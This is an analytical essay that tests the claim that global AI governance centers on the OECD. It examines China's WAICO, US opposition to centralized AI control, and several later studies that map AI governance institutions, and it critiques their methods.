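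This fits poorly with the idea of a "gravitational pull". Seven of the nine founding countries belong to the OECD, the OECD was already hosting GPAI, and the network needed administrative support. If established organizations routinely drew in new ones, the OECD should have ended up hosting this one. The network's members decided that technical work on advanced models did not need the OECD. They may have wanted to keep sensitive test results among themselves, or learned from GPAI's troubles that a hosted partnership can lose its independence.

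### China's organization

China belonged to neither GPAI nor the testing network. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, warning that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. The signatories include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, none of which belongs to the OECD. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered approach", and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*,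 calls the agreement a treaty. Xinhua counts the 29 signatories as founding members but does not mention ratification, so WAICO is best described as founded by a signed agreement that may not yet be in force.

Chinese leaders present WAICO as a remedy for exclusion. Xi Jinping said it answered the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China argued in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in 2023, that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed exclusive groups that hold others back and wanted the UN to have the leading role. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's initiative.

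WAICO bypasses the OECD, but it does not obviously contradict the OECD's principles. The phrase "beneficial, safe and fair" would fit in the OECD Recommendation, and China has not renounced the G20 text of 2019. Schmitt took China's support for that text as a sign that it had subscribed to shared principles, and in a loose sense it still does. But he could not infer from the text which organizations China would choose to work through. A government can accept the vocabulary of trustworthy AI and still build a separate organization to decide what the words mean. Schmitt partly anticipated this when he wrote that China would promote its own reading of AI ethics abroad.

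WAICO could also draw in countries that the OECD would like to have. Indonesia has applied to join the OECD but is already a founding member of WAICO. Membership in one does not rule out membership in the other, and Indonesia seems to want both for now.

### The American position

The United States rejects the idea of global AI governance. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. That September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. He repeated the point in Delhi in February 2026, where he argued that countries secure their sovereignty by owning and using the best technology, and offered them American technology.

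The administration's alternative is to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. In December 2025 it also launched Pax Silica, a coalition of partner countries to secure the supply chains for AI. This is international cooperation, but the United States picks the partners and the subject is mostly trade and security. Beijing wants more countries to take part in governing AI, while Washington doubts that there should be a global forum for it at all. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the two governments moving further apart.

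American criticism extends to the OECD. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, lists the OECD with the UN, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that have proposed frameworks for AI. It supports cooperation among like-minded countries, but states that too many of these efforts have favored burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. The plan does not specify which criticism applies to which body. The criticism about Chinese companies hardly fits the OECD, because China is not a member, but the criticism about codes of conduct could apply to the Hiroshima process.

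The United States has been less hostile to the OECD and the G7 than to the UN. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organizations, but not from the OECD. The United States also joined the rest of the G7 in a June 2025 leaders' statement on AI, which focused on adoption and economic growth.

The OECD still has reason to be careful. The United States pays the largest share of its budget, and the OECD normally needs the agreement of all its members to adopt a recommendation. A dispute over taxes suggests what American opposition can do. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the global tax deal negotiated at the OECD had no force in the United States. A year later, the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the deal's minimum tax. The AI Principles cost American companies nothing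 comparable, so the United States has less reason to attack them, but it could block any revision that made them stricter.

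## Later studies that mapped the same field

Schmitt judged about a dozen initiatives by reading about them, and a different method might have given a different result. Researchers have since counted institutions, scored founding documents, counted words and listened to experts. Most of them did not study the OECD specifically, so what their results show about it depends on what each method can detect.

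### An inventory of institutions

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions for *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), the largest of these studies. All three had worked on an earlier research agenda by Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which separated describing and explaining the field from judging it. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) summarize the 2025 study as finding that the field has no hierarchy and is concentrated in Europe, and that its institutions are only weakly divided by function.

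In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith describes what seems to be an earlier stage of the same project, using data for 2015 to 2024. He measures a regime complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, which roughly means how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how closely they overlap and whether any stands above the rest. He starts from the premise that "no central, regulatory institution has emerged".

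The inventory's finding of no hierarchy contradicts Schmitt only if "gravitates around" means that the OECD ranks above other bodies, a reading he came close to ruling out himself. Hierarchy depends on authority, and a text can have influence without authority.

The other two findings are harder to use as evidence. The concentration in Europe fits Schmitt's argument, since most OECD members are European, but it fits equally well with governance centered on the EU or the Council of Europe. The weak division by function counts slightly against his argument. If other bodies had come to rely on the OECD for knowledge and definitions, they should be doing less of that work themselves, and the field should be more specialized.

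These results describe the whole field and would look much the same whether the OECD were its most influential member or an average one. They do suggest that consolidation has been slow. In a handbook chapter, *The AI governance regime complex* (2026), Geith still calls the arrangements "nascent", the word Schmitt used in his title five years earlier.

### Fifteen bodies on two axes

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanted to know where China's proposed organization, WAICO, would fit. They scored 15 instruments and institutions from public documents. For each one they judged how strongly it emphasizes certain families of principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each family, and combined five of the scores into an index:

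orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that rights and safety outweigh sovereignty, development and openness. The EU AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest possible value, which requires full marks for rights and safety and nothing for the other three. The OECD AI Principles score −1.0. WAICO scores +2.0, which would result from full marks for sovereignty, development and openness, minus one point for safety.

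The study has three more scales. Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. Development, scored from 0 to 2, measures the emphasis on closing the global divide in access to AI. Formalization gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
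| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| OECD AI Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no established global body is both open to every state without a test of shared values and focused on development first. They write that AI governance no longer has a single center, and they see a second pole forming opposite the Western bodies.

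They acknowledge the main weaknesses. They did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores. They also assessed WAICO from a founding statement, in which drafters can promise anything, but assessed several of its rivals from negotiated legal texts.

The index counts three families on the positive side and only two on the negative side, so a document that gives full weight to all five scores +1.0 rather than zero. UNESCO's recommendation also scores +1.0. It is open to every member state and falls on the development side of zero, but Guey and colleagues treat it as near the center and leave it out of the supposedly empty corner. On their scoring, the gap that WAICO is meant to fill exists but is half a point wide, since a change of that size in one family would put UNESCO's recommendation level with China's 2023 initiative.

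In July 2026, after the draft appeared in June, 29 countries signed an agreement that would probably raise WAICO's formalization score. The list of signatories also allows an early check of two of the study's predictions, that WAICO would attract developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies and that its membership would overlap little with GPAI's. At least six of the 29, including China, Indonesia and Russia, belong to neither the OECD nor GPAI. This is limited early support for the predictions, though Russia doesn't really fit the first one's description of developing countries.

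In the study, the OECD Principles score −1.0 on orientation and 0.50 on breadth, close to the averages of about −1.2 and 0.43 for the eight Western and like-minded entries. This makes them typical of the group but doesn't show that the OECD leads it, since the scores could be similar whether the others copied the OECD or the OECD copied them.

The selection of 15 also leaves out the G20, where China and Russia supported values taken from the OECD. This was the connection that mattered most to Schmitt. Guey and colleagues discuss the G20 only as a possible rival for WAICO's position. GPAI has its own row, but its scores come from its founding statement of 2020, four years before the merger. The study can show that the OECD and WAICO have different members and purposes, but not whether WAICO's members use the OECD's texts.

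### What word counts can show

In *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI* (2026), Ramich, Potemkina and Demina of RUDN University in Moscow reach a similar view of two camps by a different method. They contrast a liberal model of AI governance, which the United States and the EU promote in different versions, with a Chinese model that puts state sovereignty first. They chose official documents from 2017 to 2025 and counted keywords they associated with each model.

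They call the OECD the normative core of the liberal bloc, where American and European ideas merge. They see the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, as the arena where the liberal and Chinese models compete. By their account, China now supplies more than half of the contributions to the ITU's standards work.

Their evidence for the merger at the OECD is a count of terms in the 2019 AI Principles. "Human rights" appears 12 times and "rule of law" three times, which they count as European terms, and "risk management" and "accountability" appear eight times each, which they count as American. But their own figures do not support calling the last two terms American, since neither occurs in the two US executive orders they counted, from 2019 and 2020. Both become common in the American documents of 2022 and 2023. If these counts show any influence,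 it could as easily have run from the OECD to the United States, which would support Schmitt's argument, but two short executive orders are too little evidence to establish the direction.

The comparisons over time are even weaker. "Accountability" rises from eight mentions in the OECD's 2019 principles to 132 in a 2025 OECD report on AI in government, but the report is much longer, so the increase is weak evidence about the OECD's priorities. The 2025 figures also include the Recommendation on AI, which contains the same principles, with only three mentions of "accountability". For the 2019 figures, Ramich and colleagues cite a web page that they consulted in November 2025, after the OECD had revised the principles.

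The ITU counts have the same problem. "SDGs", short for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, occurs 2,131 times in the 2024 document and never in one of the two 2025 documents. The 2024 document is a catalog of AI projects across the UN system, while that 2025 document is about technical standards, so the gap reflects their subjects rather than a change in the ITU's priorities. Dividing each count by the document's length would have removed some of this distortion, and comparing documents of the same type would have removed more.

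A word count also doesn't show what a word means in context. Ramich and colleagues find "development" eight times in the 2019 principles, while Guey and colleagues score the same principles zero for development. Both can be right, because the word may refer to economic growth or to building AI systems, and Guey and colleagues looked only for a commitment to close the gap between countries.

The description of the OECD as a liberal core is still plausible, because its membership and the politics of its founding texts support it. But Ramich and colleagues examined only two international organizations, so they could not have found that the G7, UNESCO or the Council of Europe was the core instead.

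### Anchors and hooks

Experts who work with these documents make a larger claim for the OECD. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings runs with the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, met in April 2026 to discuss ways of mapping AI governance. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants saw the OECD AI Principles and definition as "among the closest to a universal anchor".

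The term "anchor" comes from Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft toolkit published jointly with Microsoft. The toolkit defines an anchor as an instrument that other governance efforts build on, and a hook as an instrument that extends an anchor to another subject or level of detail. The same document can be both. The Hiroshima reporting framework, for example, is an anchor for instruments on managing risk and a hook where it connects to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

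The toolkit arranges instruments in a "stack", with broad declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and technical standards at the bottom. The stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. A second tool, the map, plots each layer against subjects such as transparency and safety. Anchors and hooks show which instruments on the map are connected and where connections are missing.

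This framework comes closer than the other methods to what Schmitt meant. An anchor matters because others build on it, and it needs no authority over them. Partnership on AI also accepts that different actors may treat different instruments as anchors, so a field with several anchors would still be polycentric. Participants in the forum worried about "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as foundations that the label no longer helps anyone decide where to begin.

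The forum's view is weak evidence, though, because the discussion followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what was said but not who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell how many people held it or whether any of them worked for the OECD. Tanner's colleagues include Andrew Wyckoff, the former OECD director. The toolkit's map also takes some of its subjects from the OECD AI Principles and the rest from an American framework for managing AI risk, so the OECD's text will tend to fit it well.

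The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the OECD a special place in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, which argues that repeated declarations on AI lose their force when nothing follows from them. He distinguishes soft law that prepares the way for binding rules from soft law that replaces them. To tell them apart, he looks for a review date, a plan for a binding successor, duties assigned to particular actors, and monitoring. UNESCO's recommendation and the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits all fail his test.

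Floridi writes that only the OECD Principles "arguably qualify" as preparation for law, because the OECD reviews how governments apply them and because they are part of the legislative history of the EU AI Act. He has no evident reason to favour the OECD, since he helped write earlier European principles that he also credits with shaping the Act. But he attributes the OECD's success partly to the EU's power to legislate. The OECD depended on the EU because principles can lead to law only where a government is willing to pass it.

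### Whether one center is desirable

None of this shows that AI governance ought to have a center. The proposal that attracted the most attention was for a strong center. Klein and Patrick recount that in spring 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee the most powerful AI, and that UN Secretary-General Guterres soon supported the idea.

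Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) had already drawn on the history of other international regimes to address the question in their title, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They define centralization as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralized under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is not.

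A strong central body can keep rules consistent. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without such a body, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer by encouraging substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Centralization also saves money, which matters most to poor countries and civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

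The first argument against a single institution is that it could take too long to set up. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and AI changes faster than the climate regime did. A single institution also gives companies a single target for lobbying. It must choose between strict rules and wide membership, because powerful countries tend to stay out of strict agreements. If it turns out badly, it may block better ideas for years, which Cihon and colleagues call "a fate worse than fragmentation". They think a well-designed body with a manageable mandate could be worth having, but advise governments to watch the existing institutions first.

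Most of these benefits and drawbacks apply only weakly to the OECD, because it has no authority over other bodies. It can save each government from writing its own definition of an AI system, but it cannot frighten treaty negotiators as the WTO does. It avoids the choice between strictness and breadth mainly by requiring little. However, when many lawmakers copy one text, they also copy its mistakes. That risk does apply to the OECD, which has already had to rewrite its definition once.

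Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, oppose consolidation altogether. They want a "network of networks" modeled on the internet, where many forums work in parallel and one can fail without stopping the rest. Some forums will duplicate each other's work, but Kerry and colleagues regard this as a natural experiment that shows which approaches succeed.

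In their account, the G7 is the incubator of AI governance and the OECD is another hub. Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7 in 2016, and the G7 passed it to the OECD, where it grew into the AI Principles. The Hiroshima process also went from the G7 to the OECD. This account uses much of the same history as Schmitt's, but in it a few governments take the initiative and the OECD develops it. Wyckoff is a co-author here too, so any bias he may have toward his former employer did not lead him to put the OECD first.

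The internet analogy may support the case for a modest center of AI governance more than Kerry and colleagues intend. No single body runs the internet, but its networks can exchange traffic only because they share technical protocols. A distributed system of AI governance would need some common language, and the OECD's definition of AI is an obvious candidate. Kerry and colleagues concede that the internet's loose governance let harmful information spread and left engineers to add security and privacy later.

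Floridi is more critical of fragmentation. A multinational company can choose the most lenient forum and pay people to follow the others, but a poor community subject to an algorithm's decisions cannot. He wants institutions with delegated authority and the power to impose consequences. However, the United States, which has the most AI to regulate, rejects centralized control of AI outright and so does not support his proposal.

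Governments could also strengthen existing institutions by widening their membership and dividing the work more clearly. That would avoid the long negotiation over a new body, but the same rivalries that weaken these institutions would make it hard to agree on who gets which task.

### Where the methods agree and clash

None of these studies finds that one institution is in charge of global AI governance. The inventory, the coding of 15 bodies and the word counts all describe a divided field, and the forum's participants assumed it was fragmented. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guey and colleagues built on the inventory and hardly anyone in 2021 or since has claimed that a single institution is in charge.

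The disagreement is about how far the OECD's influence extends. Guey and colleagues and Ramich and colleagues place the OECD on one side of a divided world, while the forum's participants see its principles and definition as close to universal. Much of the conflict disappears once the organization is separated from its texts. Indonesia, for example, can join WAICO and still use the OECD's definition in a law. Examining membership and purpose will reveal a boundary there, but tracing borrowed wording may not.

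These studies leave open how much countries outside the Western group actually use the OECD's work. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues proposed, among other methods for monitoring AI governance, a network analysis of which institutions' documents cite which others, with a measure of how central each institution is. Applying it to the hundred or more bodies in the inventory could show whether references to the OECD come from Asia, Africa and the UN system or mainly from Brussels, Washington and Tokyo. Citations would not prove that anyone changed a policy, but counting them would provide quantitative evidence on a claim that Schmitt made by judgment. Cihon and colleagues also suggested that the OECD's own AI observatory or a coordinating board at the UN might review the results regularly, and the UN would be the better choice for this question.
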